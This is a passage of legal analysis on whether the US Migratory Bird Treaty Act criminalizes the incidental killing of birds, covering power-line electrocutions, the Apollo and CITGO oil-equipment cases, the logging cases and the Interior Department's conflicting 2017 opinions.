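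These estimates are uncertain. Scavengers carried off some carcasses before anyone could count them, which makes the rates too low. The searches were at least three months apart, so most carcasses had decayed too much for the biologists to tell what had killed the bird, and the rates could be too high if power lines did not kill all of them. In 2003 and 2004 the team searched every distribution pole in the Rangely field every month, but still could not establish the cause of death for more than 40 percent of the birds. In a carcass experiment, scavengers removed 55.6 percent of hawks and owls but only 6.8 percent of golden eagles, so a simple count would overstate eagles' share of the deaths.

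The figures in the criminal case allow a rough check of the biologists' range. Thirty-eight birds at 3,096 poles over 29 months is about 0.005 birds per pole per year, which is within that range, although the 38 included injured birds.

The risk from a whole network is easy to calculate. If *p* is the average number of deaths per pole per year and there are *n* poles, the expected number of deaths is *np*. Because *p* is so small, it is also roughly the chance that a given pole kills a bird in a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one death somewhere on the network is

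1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of poles | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one death in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 to 0.0112 | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.36 to 1.12 | 30% to 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 to 11.2 | 97% to more than 99.9% |
| 3,096 (the Rangely field) | 11 to 35 | more than 99.9% |

Some poles are more dangerous than others. Dwyer, Gerber and colleagues compared the locations of 59 electrocutions at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico with their estimates of how many poles stood in each area, in *Power Pole Density and Avian Electrocution Risk in the Western United States*. Electrocutions were less frequent where poles were sparse. Uneven risk does not reduce the chance of at least one death, as long as the average risk stays the same and the deaths are still independent. But if deaths come in clusters, with many in one year and none in the next, the chance of a year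 without any is higher than in the table, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

Given these numbers, whether a bird's death is "a probable consequence of the actor's conduct" depends on how much conduct is considered at once. Putting up one pole is very unlikely to kill a bird, but running a thousand is very likely to kill at least one. Babcock did not discuss whether to consider the poles separately or together, but he treated Moon Lake's power lines as a whole. Otherwise, the cooperative could have divided its business into 3,096 separate acts and argued that each was harmless.

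Drivers raise the same problem as the million picture windows, because a court that considers them one at a time will find that each probably killed no birds. It will reach the opposite result if one company does all the harm. Courts have a practical reason to treat the company differently, since it can fit guards on thousands of poles and a driver can do nothing comparable. But the foreseeability test does not reliably select the activities that kill the most birds.

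A court that compared the cost of a guard with the harm it prevents would not have to decide whether the relevant conduct was one pole or the network, but it would have to put a value on an eagle. A $150 retrofit that stopped every death at an average pole would prevent 0.0036 to 0.0112 deaths a year, which is about $13,000 to $42,000 in one-time spending for each yearly death prevented. Protecting a new pole costs $8 to $12, which lowers the figure to about $700 to $3,300. These ratios are the same for one pole or a thousand, because the spending and the deaths prevented both grow in proportion to the number of poles.

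Guards don't prevent every death. Lehman and colleagues found that the electrocution rate at Rangely was 47 percent lower in 2003 and 2004 than in 1999, after several years of retrofitting. They had no estimate of how many raptors used the field in 1999, so some of the decline may have had another cause. They advised utilities to monitor lines on a large scale and work first on the places where the most birds are at risk.

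### Birds in the heater-treaters

The Tenth Circuit adopted the proximate cause test in 2010, in a case about much smaller birds and oil equipment called heater-treaters. A heater-treater is a metal cylinder, up to 20 feet high, that separates oil from water after a pump brings the mixture out of the ground. The ones in this case had exhaust pipes about nine inches across. Birds crawled into the pipes to nest, and some could not get out.

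In December 2005, after an anonymous tip, an agent of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service inspected more than a dozen heater-treaters belonging to Apollo Energies, a Kansas oil company. About half contained the remains of birds. A wider search of southeastern Kansas in February 2006 found more than 300 dead birds, ten of which the Service identified as protected species. A government witness testified that the problem was "brand new to the Service".

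The Service started with a warning campaign. It sent letters to 36 oil companies, including Apollo, distributed a poster through equipment suppliers and spoke at industry meetings. A television station and the Associated Press also covered the problem. Until the end of 2006, the Service recommended no prosecutions over heater-treaters.

Agents returned in April 2007 and found a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, in Apollo's equipment. They also found four protected birds in heater-treaters belonging to Dale Walker, who did business as Red Cedar Oil. Walker reportedly told them, "that's not good." He then put metal caps on his exhaust pipes. A year later an agent found another protected bird in one of his heater-treaters, this time lodged in the louvers, movable slats near the base that gave access to the heating equipment.

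A magistrate judge convicted Apollo on one count and Walker on two, fining Apollo $1,500 and Walker $250 per count. Both appealed, arguing that the offence required a guilty mind and that, if it did not, convicting them was unconstitutional.

### Why Walker won once and lost once

Judge Tymkovich (2010), writing for the court in *United States of America v. Apollo Energies, Inc*, rejected the first argument because the 1997 strict liability ruling bound the judges. The judges also had no doubt that a heater-treater could take or kill a bird. The appeal therefore depended on fair notice, the constitutional requirement that people be able to know in advance what conduct is criminal.

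The judges did not think the Act was too vague, writing that the acts it prohibits "may be legion, but they are not vague". But fair notice also bears on the ordinary acts that lead to a bird's death. Someone who has no reason to expect that leaving a pipe uncovered will kill birds has no reason to think it might be a crime. The court decided that this was the same problem as causation, and that requiring proximate cause solved both. The Act would reach its "constitutional breaking point" if prosecutors used it against people who could not reasonably have foreseen any harm to birds.

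According to a footnote, the defendant must be able to foresee the danger to birds, not the legal rule. Ignorance of the law is no excuse, so it made no difference whether Apollo and Walker had heard of the Act. Their liability depended on what they knew, or should have known, about birds dying in their heater-treaters.

Apollo's conviction stood because the company had known about the problem for nearly a year and a half before the flicker died. It admitted that it had not covered some of the pipes, even though the Service had suggested it. The court said that Apollo in effect "knew its equipment was a bird trap that could kill".

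The appeals court reversed Walker's first conviction. The Service had not sent him the 2006 letter, he did not belong to the trade association that heard its presentation, and he had missed the news reports. He testified that he knew nothing of the problem before the April 2007 search, and the agent in charge did not dispute this. The magistrate judge had found that oil operators had known about the problem for some time, but the appeals court saw no substantial evidence that they knew about it before the campaign.

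By April 2008 Walker knew that birds crawled into exhaust pipes. He argued that he had fixed the pipes and did not know the louvers posed any danger. The court held that once he knew about the pipes, he could reasonably have foreseen that birds would get into other openings too, and it upheld the second conviction.

The reversal of the first conviction is harder to justify. Four protected birds were lying in Walker's own equipment, and if he had looked inside, he would presumably have known as much as the Service did. The judges focused far more on what others had told him than on what he could have found out himself. This rule rewards operators for not checking, although the words "should have had" in the footnote would allow a later court to be stricter.

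The ruling binds federal trial courts in six states. The American Bird Conservancy's *Court Rulings Could Weaken Protections for Migratory Birds* lists them as Oklahoma, Kansas, New Mexico, Colorado, Wyoming and Utah. The owner of an open oil tank in one of those states would have trouble arguing that a duck's death in it was unforeseeable, because the government was already prosecuting oil companies in Colorado over bird deaths in open pits in 1973.

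### Is this negligence under another name?

Robbins (2012), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, argued that the Tenth Circuit had abandoned strict liability in all but name. Calling a harm foreseeable means that somebody should have foreseen it, and "should have known" is the usual test for negligence. Strict liability is supposed to make people look for dangers they don't know about, which it cannot do if ignorance is a defence.

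She also thought the court had misunderstood proximate cause, which in her account is mostly about events that come between the conduct and the harm. If a criminal tampers with a product on its way to the shops, the manufacturer is not the proximate cause of the injuries. No such event occurred in Kansas, where birds climbed into the equipment and died. On her reading of the Supreme Court's cases, fair notice depends on whether a person should expect the government to regulate an activity. Anyone who runs an oil business should expect that, whether or not he knows about the birds.

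Robbins's argument about fair notice is strong. The Tenth Circuit relied heavily on *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a person who had not registered as a felon and did not know that the law required it. It is odd for the Tenth Circuit to base a rule about ignorance of facts on a case about ignorance of the law, while also saying that knowledge of the law is irrelevant.

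She also overstates what the court did by reading the opinion as requiring the government to warn each operator in writing before it could prosecute. The judges considered the trade association and the news reports too, and they would have had no reason to do that if only a letter counted. She also wrote that Walker did nothing to screen his heater-treaters after the warning, but he had capped the pipes.

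The best reply to her relies on the caps. A negligent person runs a risk he should have foreseen and also fails to take reasonable care to prevent it. The Tenth Circuit required only that the risk be foreseeable. Walker's caps dealt with the only route he knew birds had used, and a jury might well have thought them a reasonable precaution. The court did not ask whether they were. Once it found that he could have foreseen a death in the louvers, he was guilty.

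The same difference would matter to a utility that had put the recommended guards on all its poles. If an eagle still died, the utility could defend itself against a negligence charge by showing that it had taken reasonable care. That defence would fail under the Tenth Circuit's rule, because the utility knew that the guards would not save every bird.

Hamilton replies to the objection differently, saying that proximate cause only ensures that a death is closely enough connected to the company's conduct, while strict liability keeps up the pressure to prevent deaths. She thinks a negligence standard would be too weak because a company could persuade a jury that a reasonable business would not have predicted the particular way a bird died. But Walker escaped his first conviction on very similar grounds, so the test does bring back part of negligence. Prosecutors in the six states don't have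 to prove that a company was careless, but they do have to prove that it knew or should have known of the danger.

Robbins proposed that the government adopt regulations, or at least a written policy, confining prosecutions to industrial, commercial and unusually hazardous activities. Within those limits liability would be truly strict. Homeowners and ordinary drivers would know they were safe from prosecution, and companies would have a reason to inspect their equipment before a government agent did. The drawback is that somebody in Walker's position in 2007 would be a criminal because of a danger the Service had discovered only 16 months earlier. That may be tolerable when the penalty is a $250 fine, but it would be much harder to defend if the penalty were six months in jail. The Tenth Circuit noted that severe fines and jail time would call for proof of a guilty mind, though neither defendant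 had developed the point.

A foreseeability limit does not protect a company that already knows its equipment kills birds, and careful carcass counts make it easier to prove that the company could foresee more deaths. This is a particular problem for wind farms, whose operators can expect some deaths however careful they are. Mastic (2014), in *Over-Criminalizing the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, therefore criticized the Tenth Circuit's decision as too broad, the opposite of Robbins's objection. She saw a trend toward broad readings of the Act in some of the best states for wind power and warned of grave effects on renewable energy. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected the Tenth Circuit's approach in 2015 in a case about an oil refinery's uncovered tanks.

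## Logging and CITGO's uncovered tanks: only acts aimed at birds

The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2015) contains the fullest defence by an appeals court of the directed-act reading, under which the Act covers only acts aimed at birds, such as shooting or trapping them. So a company that lets ducks die in its oil commits no crime, even if it knows they are dying. The judges said they agreed with two earlier appeals courts that had ruled on logging in national forests, though one of those rulings was much narrower.

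### Logging and the spotted owl

In *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans* (1991), conservation groups sued to stop the government from selling timber in old-growth forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The Ninth Circuit ruled for them under a forest management statute, upholding an order that blocked timber sales in the owl's habitat in the national forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California until the Forest Service adopted standards to keep the owl viable. But the court rejected their claim that cutting down the owl's habitat amounted to "taking" owls under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

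The judges observed that the Interior Department's definition of "take" describes "physical conduct of the sort engaged in by hunters and poachers". They also thought Congress had deliberately chosen to forbid "harm" in the Endangered Species Act and not in the bird Act. They did not reject the FMC and Corbin Farm decisions, reasoning that poison kills birds directly while the loss of a forest leads to deaths only indirectly.

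The ruling itself is therefore about habitat loss. The remark about hunters and poachers is much broader, and taken alone would exclude the poisonings too. *Incidental Take Prohibited Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2017), an Interior Department Solicitor's opinion defending the broad reading of the Act, favors the narrower interpretation of the ruling and cites a later case as support. In that case, which concerned a federal agency's approval of a wind farm, a trial judge in southern California wrote in 2014 that in the Ninth Circuit the Act did not prohibit incidental take from otherwise lawful activity. The appeals court agreed with the result in 2016, but for a different reason, that an agency does not itself take birds by granting permission to a company that might. The Solicitor inferred that the judges would not have needed this reason if the owl case had already excluded all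 incidental take. That is some evidence for the narrower interpretation, but courts often choose the narrowest ground available without rejecting the others.

### Nesting birds in the Ozarks

In the Eighth Circuit's *Newton County Wildlife Association v. United States Forest Service* (1997), a local wildlife association and the Sierra Club challenged four timber sales in the Ozark National Forest in Arkansas. The Forest Service conceded that the logging would disrupt nesting birds and kill some of them, so the case involved bird deaths as well as loss of habitat.

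The groups lost anyway. The judges wrote that treating the Act as an absolute ban on conduct that indirectly kills birds, such as timber harvesting, would stretch it "far beyond the bounds of reason". They said "take" and "kill" both mean the physical conduct of hunters and poachers. They credited the Ninth Circuit with this view, although that court had been describing the definition of "take".

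Read literally, the passage excludes all unintended killing. How far it binds later courts is less clear. The judges agreed with the trial court that the groups could not bring a separate claim under the bird Act, and they doubted that the Act applied to federal agencies. They called their conclusions about the Act's scope "necessarily tentative" because they had not heard from the Fish and Wildlife Service. The Department of the Interior dismisses the passage as dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the court's decision.

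The word "indirectly" is puzzling too. If chicks die when a logger fells the tree they nest in, he has killed them about as directly as anyone can without meaning to. In the mid-1990s, trial judges in Georgia and Illinois distinguished such deaths from loss of habitat, though an appeals court reversed the Georgia decision for other reasons. A judge in Indiana rejected that distinction in *Mahler v. United States Forest Service* (1996), holding that the Act covers only activities "intended to harm birds or to exploit harm to birds". The Eighth Circuit cited his decision with approval.

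In *United States v. Brigham Oil and Gas, L.P.* (2012), Daniel Hovland, a federal trial judge in North Dakota, treated the passage as controlling, though it was tentative, and dismissed charges against three oil companies over seven dead birds. Investigators had found the birds in or near reserve pits, which hold drilling waste, or beside a wetland that one pit had overflowed into. Hovland called the use of these pits "legal, commercially-useful activity" and wrote that if the Justice Department wanted to prosecute it, the department should ask Congress to change the law.

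He may have been too quick to call the pits legal. State rules required a company to put a net over any pit it had not cleaned up within 90 days of completing its operation. Brigham finished drilling in November 2010, and in May 2011 an agent found two dead mallards at its pit, which had no net. If the end of drilling counted as completion, Brigham was already breaking the rule by then, though the agent's statement did not establish when the ducks had died. On the directed-act reading, a violation would have made no difference, because leaving a pit uncovered is not an act aimed at birds, even when it is illegal.

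### Ducks and pelicans in CITGO's tanks

CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, ran its wastewater through separators that removed about 70 percent of the separable oil. The water then went into two tanks, each 30 feet tall and 240 feet across, which kept the flow to later treatment steady. Unlike the separators, the tanks had no roofs. Oil that the separators had missed collected on top of the water. In March 2002 state inspectors made a surprise visit and found 130,000 barrels of oil floating in the tanks.

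The tanks stood beside a ship channel on a major route for migratory birds. Judge John Rainey summarised the evidence about the birds in *United States v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (S.D. Tex. 2012). Witnesses had seen oil-covered birds in the tanks as early as 1997, and contractors who cleaned the tanks testified that bird bones clogged their vacuum filters. An environmental manager had suggested nets to a senior manager in the mid-1990s. After seeing a dead duck in about 1998, he told senior management that any such death would violate the Act. Rainey found that CITGO knew about the deaths for years and "did nothing to stop it".

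In 2007, Rainey convicted CITGO, without a jury, on three of five counts of taking migratory birds. The fine was the maximum of $15,000 per count, in addition to $2 million under the Clean Air Act for the missing roofs. The number of birds is uncertain. Rainey wrote that the indictment alleged ten, found in April and May 2003, but the appeals opinion lists the remains of 35, including five white pelicans and twenty ducks whose species it doesn't name. The longer list may include birds from the two counts on which Rainey acquitted CITGO.

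Rainey adopted the Tenth Circuit's foreseeability test, which CITGO's managers plainly met. He also distinguished the company from drivers and cat owners on the ground that leaving the tanks uncovered was illegal. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit held that the tanks were not "oil-water separators", the equipment for which the Clean Air Act regulation required roofs, and reversed the Clean Air Act convictions. It added that breaking some other law does not make a bird death a crime under the bird Act. A Texas rule did require operators to screen or cover large open tanks with oil on the surface, and it included a warning about penalties under the bird Act, but prosecutors had not charged CITGO with breaking it.

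The appeals court reversed the three bird convictions as well, because it concluded that CITGO had not "taken" any birds.

### What "take" meant in 1918

Judge Edith Jones, who wrote the opinion, began with the meaning of "take". When Congress uses a term that has an established meaning in the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, courts presume that it intends that meaning. Quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's 1995 dissent in a case about the Endangered Species Act, Jones wrote that to "take" wildlife is to "reduce those animals, by killing or capturing, to human control". She added, "One does not reduce an animal to human control accidentally or by omission".

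Much of the argument depends on that sentence, and Jones cited no authority for it. The Department of the Interior replies that the old sources describe capturing or killing game as taking it, but do not limit taking to those acts. It adds that neither Jones nor Scalia could cite a case in which a court threw out a prosecution because the facts fell outside the common-law meaning.

This reply shows that Jones had not proved her premise, but the premise may still be true. The government had relied on a 1920 dictionary that gave many meanings of "take", but she had a fair answer: a word can have many meanings in general and only one in game law. It would also have been odd English in 1918 to say that the owner of a pond had taken a duck that drowned in it.

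The department has a stronger argument from its own regulation, which defines "take" to include pursuing and wounding. Under the regulation, a hunter who wounds a goose that flies away has taken it, even though no one has control of it, so the regulation doesn't fit the common-law definition. Jones thought the regulation supported her. It does fit a looser version of her view, that only acts aimed at birds count, since pursuit is always deliberate and hunters usually wound birds by shooting at them.

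The phrase "by any means or in any manner" did not persuade her to read "take" more broadly. She wrote that hunting is deliberate whether people use bows, shotguns or air rifles. But the word "hunting" already implies a purpose, and the dispute is over whether "take" does too.

### The contrast with the Endangered Species Act

Jones next argued that Congress knows how to cover accidents when it wants to. She pointed to the Endangered Species Act, which forbids harassing and harming, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which also forbids harassing. Federal regulations interpret "harass" in both laws to cover some negligent acts, and the bird Act contains neither "harass" nor "harm."

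Congress wrote those definitions more than fifty years after the bird Act, so they are weak evidence of what "take" meant in 1918. The absence of "harm" from the bird Act is also more relevant to the owl case than to CITGO's. The other verbs in the Endangered Species Act's definition do not obviously cover habitat destruction, so the omission is a good reason not to prosecute someone under the bird Act for cutting down an owl's forest. But both Acts list "kill", so the omission has little bearing on a duck that lands in oil and dies.

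In a footnote, Jones pointed out that Congress amended the bird Act in 1974, the year after it passed the Endangered Species Act, without broadening "take". Judge Babcock had argued the opposite in the Moon Lake case, on the grounds that Congress amended the Act in 1986, eight years after the FMC decision, without overturning that decision. Neither argument is strong, because legislators leave laws alone for many reasons, including lack of time.

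### The Navy's exemption

The government also cited the 2002 exemption for military exercises as evidence for the broad reading. Jones replied that this argument "makes no sense", because one narrow exception could not have "implicitly and hugely expanded" the Act.

That reply doesn't address the Department of the Interior's better version of the argument, that legislators thought the Act already covered incidental take. But the department goes too far when it says that the exemption would be "a legal nullity" if the Act didn't cover incidental take, since Congress had to overcome a court order against the training whatever the Act meant. Jones similarly noted that the appeals courts disagreed in 2002, and that Congress could solve one problem without settling the disagreement.

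In 2009, a federal judge in New Mexico tried to reconcile the exemption with the narrow reading. According to the department, the judge treated the military exercises as direct taking, much like hunting, so the exemption implied nothing about oil pits. This does not help Jones, because nobody in the exercises was aiming at birds, so on her reading the military would not have taken any.

### An act, but no guilty mind

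Jones accepted that the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence, but held that the government must still prove a prohibited act. She wrote that the FMC and Apollo decisions "confuse the mens rea and the actus reus". A hunter who mistakes one kind of bird for another is guilty because he acted deliberately against a bird. A driver who accidentally hits a bird has not taken it, and neither has the owner of a power line that a bird flies into.

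This is a fair criticism of the FMC opinion, but it does not decide the case. Jones quoted a criminal law textbook's rule that a crime of action requires at least an intention to make the bodily movement involved. The driver and CITGO both satisfy that rule, because he means to drive and it meant to run its tanks. Only Jones's definition of "take" separates them from the hunter. If that definition is wrong, the distinction between act and mind is not enough to support her conclusion.

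A case in one of Jones's footnotes does not fit easily with her definition. In 1990 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Van Fossan, who had spread poisoned corn and wheat to get rid of birds that gathered on his property. He meant to poison birds that the Act does not protect, but the grain killed common grackles and mourning doves, which are protected. Jones wrote that this would be a crime on her reading too.

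So the act must be aimed at birds, but not necessarily at protected ones. Yet it is hard to see how Van Fossan brought a dove under human control by leaving out grain that killed it. If his conviction was right, "take" includes some killing that gives nobody control of the bird. Liability then depends on whether the act was aimed at birds, and the common-law definition matters much less than Jones suggested.

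Knowing about the danger makes no difference on this reading. A farmer who poisons a dove while trying to poison other birds is guilty even if he had no idea doves were nearby, but if he was spraying for insects, he is innocent even if he has watched doves die in that field every year. CITGO was in the same position as the farmer spraying for insects. Its managers had repeatedly heard about bird deaths at the tanks, but the tanks were there to hold wastewater.

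### Windows, cars and cats

Jones's last argument was that the government's reading would turn millions of people into criminals. She cited Fish and Wildlife Service estimates from 2002, which later research has revised. They put annual bird deaths at 97 million to 976 million from windows, about 60 million from cars, and 39 million from cats in Wisconsin alone. She wrote that if every foreseeable death is an offence, the owners of large windows, communication towers, wind turbines, cars and cats may all be guilty.

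Jones was right that the foreseeability test leaves many ordinary people exposed. Supporters of the broad reading answer that the test protects most of them. It does protect someone whose window has never killed a bird, but it stops protecting people once they have had a warning. Dale Walker, the Kansas oil operator, could no longer plead ignorance after agents found birds in his exhaust pipes. The same reasoning should apply to a cat owner who finds a dead robin on the doormat, because the owner can then foresee the next one. A court might say that the cat killed the robin and the owner did not, but the owner let the cat out and could predict that it would hunt.

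Courts and regulators could protect homeowners, drivers and pet owners without limiting the Act to acts aimed at birds. A court could ask whether the person took reasonable care, a defence that Judge MacBride left open in the Corbin Farm case. The Act forbids killing birds "unless and except as permitted by regulations", so the Interior Department could also permit deaths from houses, private cars and pets while keeping the ban for industrial tanks. Babcock mentioned this power in the Moon Lake case as one reason the broad reading would not lead to absurd results. Regulation is an imperfect answer, because cat owners would depend on a rule that the next administration could repeal.

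If surprising results are a reason to reject the government's reading, they also count against Jones's directed-act reading. Under that reading, a hunter who misidentifies one duck is a criminal, while a company that lets ducks die in oil for years after repeated warnings is not. Congress may have accepted that in 1918, when hunting was the main threat to birds. *Take Two* (Graf, 2017), a law journal note, argues that the Fifth Circuit decided the case wrongly. It opens with a worker who tells his supervisor that birds are dying in open tanks, sees nothing change, and then has to clean out tanks so full of bones and debris that his equipment clogs. The worker is a composite of several trial witnesses.

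### Could prosecutors charge "killing" instead?

Prosecutors had charged CITGO with taking birds, or with helping others take them, but not with killing them. Jones analyzed only the word "take", so the decision does not settle what "kill" means.

The common-law argument is much weaker for "kill", because Jones did not claim that the word had a special meaning in game law. The Department of the Interior quotes a 1915 dictionary that defines it as depriving of life "in any manner and by any means", which is almost the wording of section 703. The point about bows and rifles also loses its force, because "kill" does not imply a purpose as "hunt" does, and an open oil tank is one means by which a duck can die.

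Jones suggested in a footnote that "kill" is probably limited to deliberate acts too. She cited the FMC case, in which the Second Circuit left open whether "kill" had a meaning of its own, although that court upheld a conviction for unintended killing. She also cited another bird statute, which defines "take" to include "kill". The department draws the opposite conclusion from that definition, that Congress had already given up the narrow meaning of "take", and this seems at least as natural. Finally, she cited a 1995 Supreme Court footnote, which she read as saying that verbs such as "wound" and "kill" generally refer to deliberate actions. The department points out that the Court described only "most of" the verbs in the list and did not say that "kill" was among them.

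Hovland had a better argument in the North Dakota case. "Kill" appears in a list with "pursue", "hunt" and "capture", which people do on purpose, and courts often interpret a word in light of the words around it. He also relied on the rule of lenity, as Judge MacBride had in the Corbin Farm case. These arguments make the narrow meaning of "kill" possible, but the ordinary meaning, which includes accidental killing, is simpler.

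In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the owner of the oil tank has a complete defense to a charge of taking the duck, but a less certain defense to a charge of killing it. A trial judge there would probably give weight to Jones's footnote but would not have to follow it. The owner would have more support in the Eighth Circuit, whose judges applied the narrow meaning to both verbs. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2020) says the Interior Department's December 2017 opinion also applies that meaning to both.

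### Where the appeals courts stand

Much is at stake in the Fifth Circuit's three states, where Graf counted nearly fifty refineries, plus more than 10,000 wind turbines in Texas. He also counted two appeals courts that apply the Act to accidental deaths caused by companies and three that do not. The three include the Ninth Circuit, although its ruling dealt only with habitat and left the poisoning cases in place. The Van Fossan decision fits either reading of the Act, because Van Fossan was trying to poison birds.

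The Supreme Court declined to hear the Arkansas logging case in February 1998, as the Eighth Circuit noted when the same dispute returned to it. Such a refusal is not an endorsement of the lower court's decision. The table shows the positions of the regional appeals courts as of 2017.

| Appeals court | Case and facts | What the court held about unintended deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | FMC (1978): pesticide waste in a pond poisoned birds | Upheld the conviction for killing, at least for a company that makes a dangerous poison and lets it escape |
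| Tenth Circuit | Apollo (2010): birds died in oil equipment | The Act covers deaths that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen |
| Fifth Circuit | CITGO (2015): birds died in uncovered oil tanks | "Take" covers only deliberate acts against birds; "kill" left undecided |
| Eighth Circuit | Newton County (1997): logging would kill some nesting birds | "Take" and "kill" mean the conduct of hunters and poachers; the judges called this tentative |
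| Ninth Circuit | Seattle Audubon (1991): logging would destroy owl habitat | Loss of habitat is not "taking"; direct but unintended killing left open |
| Seventh Circuit | Van Fossan (1990): grain meant to poison other birds killed protected ones | Upheld the conviction; has not decided whether the Act covers acts that are not aimed at birds |
| First, Third, Fourth, Sixth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits | No ruling on a company's unintended killing of birds | Not decided |

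## The Interior Department's 2017 opinion and the court that struck it down

In 2017 the Interior Department gave two opposite answers to the question that divided the appeals courts. On January 10, ten days before Donald Trump took office, Solicitor Hilary Tompkins concluded that the Act prohibits incidental take. The new administration suspended that opinion in February. On December 22 Daniel Jorjani, a deputy exercising the Solicitor's authority, replaced it with *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Prohibit Incidental Take*.

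Neither opinion could change what the courts had held in Texas or Kansas, but an opinion of this kind determines whether the department's agents nationwide will treat a dead duck in an oil tank as a possible crime. Jorjani's opinion stood until August 2020, when Valerie Caproni, a federal trial judge in New York, struck it down in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (Caproni, 2020).

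### Two opinions in one year

Tompkins wrote the Department of the Interior's January opinion largely in answer to the CITGO decision. She defined the prohibited act as "any affirmative act that proximately causes a protected bird to die". The tank's owner would be guilty under that definition if running an open tank counts as an affirmative act. Tompkins didn't address the possible objection that leaving a tank uncovered is an omission.

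She also argued that the broad reading was nothing new. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had investigated hundreds of industrial hazards over forty years, and it had issued four permits to federal agencies for incidental take. Three were for ridding islands of rats or foxes, and the fourth was for seabirds caught by Hawaii's swordfish fishery. The permits would have been unnecessary if incidental take were already legal. This record is good evidence of what the Service believed, but it is little evidence of what Congress meant in 1918, because the practice began in the 1970s.

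Although the two lawyers reached different conclusions, both accepted that the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence, and neither thought the Act covered habitat loss.

| Issue | Tompkins, January 2017 | Jorjani, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Take" | Includes unintended killing | Means deliberately bringing an animal under human control |
| "Kill" | Plainly includes unintended killing | Means deliberate killing, like the verbs around it |
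| "By any means or in any manner" | Requires the broadest reasonable reading | Covers every method of hunting, from bows to shotguns |
| The 2002 military exemption | Makes sense only if the Act covers incidental take | Solved one problem without widening the Act |
| What limits liability | Proximate cause, permits and prosecutors' discretion | The purpose of the act must be to take or kill birds |

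### "Kill" among the hunting verbs

The Fifth Circuit had ruled only on "take" but suggested in a footnote that "kill" was probably just as narrow. Jorjani made that suggestion the department's position nationwide. Otherwise his opinion would have achieved little, because the department's agents could have kept investigating the same deaths as killings.

Jorjani's main argument, which Judge Hovland had also used in North Dakota, was that a word takes its meaning from the words around it (*noscitur a sociis*). The Act forbids people to "pursue, hunt, take, capture, kill" a bird. Using a 1934 dictionary, Jorjani found that pursuing, hunting and capturing all require a purpose. "Take" and "kill" can describe deliberate or accidental conduct, so he read them as covering only deliberate conduct, like the other three verbs.

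However, the list continues past "kill" to possessing, selling, shipping and carrying birds and their parts. The full list looks less uniform than its first five verbs. Possession, for example, is not much like hunting, since a person can possess a protected feather without ever having aimed anything at a bird.

Jorjani also had to explain what "kill" adds if it covers only deliberate killing. He answered that a person can hunt or pursue an animal without killing or taking it. That distinguishes "kill" from "hunt" but not from "take". In a footnote he wrote that intentional killing is a form of "human control", which was his definition of taking. On that view every deliberate killing is also a taking, so "kill" adds nothing to "take". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the statute's drafters often repeated themselves. For example, they forbade people to "transport or cause to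 be transported, carry or cause to be carried" a bird.

To show that strict liability did not settle the matter, Jorjani compared the Act with laws against selling alcohol to minors. A shopkeeper can be guilty without knowing the customer's age, but he did mean to make a sale. The comparison correctly separates the prohibited act from the defendant's state of mind. But people can kill by accident in a way they can't sell a bottle by accident, so the comparison doesn't help decide whether "kill" in the Act covers accidental deaths.

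### What Congress wanted in 1918

Jorjani's second argument drew on history, which offered plenty of evidence that Congress was worried about hunting. By one estimate, the London market used the feathers of nearly 130,000 egrets in nine months. Hunters shipped hundreds of thousands of passenger pigeons from a single nesting ground, for fifteen to twenty-five cents a dozen. The senator who sponsored the Act said its supporters only wanted "to keep pothunters from killing game out of season". Pothunters were people who shot game to eat or sell.

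Jorjani also drew on the Act's constitutional history. In 1913 Congress had passed a law regulating the hunting of migratory birds, and several courts struck it down because wild game belonged to the states. Supporters then turned to a treaty, hoping it would give Congress the power it lacked. Jorjani thought it very unlikely that legislators who were unsure whether they could regulate hunting meant to regulate all economic activity that happened to kill birds. He added that prosecutors did not apply the Act to unintended deaths until the 1970s.

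Jorjani had a fair answer to one piece of evidence on the other side, the barefoot boy whom Judge Babcock mentioned in the Moon Lake case. Jorjani pointed out that the boy throws his stone at the robin's nest. Although the boy means no harm, he aims at something the Act protects.

This history makes it likely that few members of Congress in 1918 were thinking about oil tanks, but it is weaker evidence that they meant to exclude them. Caproni relied on a Supreme Court decision from two months earlier, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees, though few legislators at the time would have expected it. Under *Bostock*, judges apply the ordinary meaning a statute's words had when it was enacted, even if its effects would have surprised the legislators who passed it. Jorjani's history therefore matters only if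 the words are ambiguous.

### The sword over ordinary business

Jorjani began the December opinion with the threat to business, writing that the broad reading "hangs the sword of Damocles" over lawful and productive work, with six months in jail and a $15,000 fine for every bird. It is doubtful that the penalty would apply to every bird, because the Ninth Circuit had held in the Corbin Farm case that one spraying is one offence no matter how many ducks it kills. Jorjani cited that case in a footnote.

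His figures for bird deaths are more persuasive. The Service estimated that cats killed 2.4 billion birds a year, building glass 303.5 million and vehicles 200 million. Electrocutions killed 5.4 million, oil pits 750,000 and wind turbines 174,000. The government had prosecuted companies for the smaller causes but not the larger ones. Jorjani argued that proximate cause could not justify this pattern, because a driver who hits a bird kills it directly, and everyone knows that cars hit birds. He also repeated a point from the Indiana logging case, that the law ordinarily requires at least negligence to punish someone for accidentally killing a human being.

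These are serious objections to strict liability for bird deaths, but Jorjani presented them mainly as a problem of vagueness, or lack of fair notice. He conceded that punishing every human-caused death would be "a clear and understandable rule". The vagueness came from the limits courts and officials had added to make the rule tolerable.

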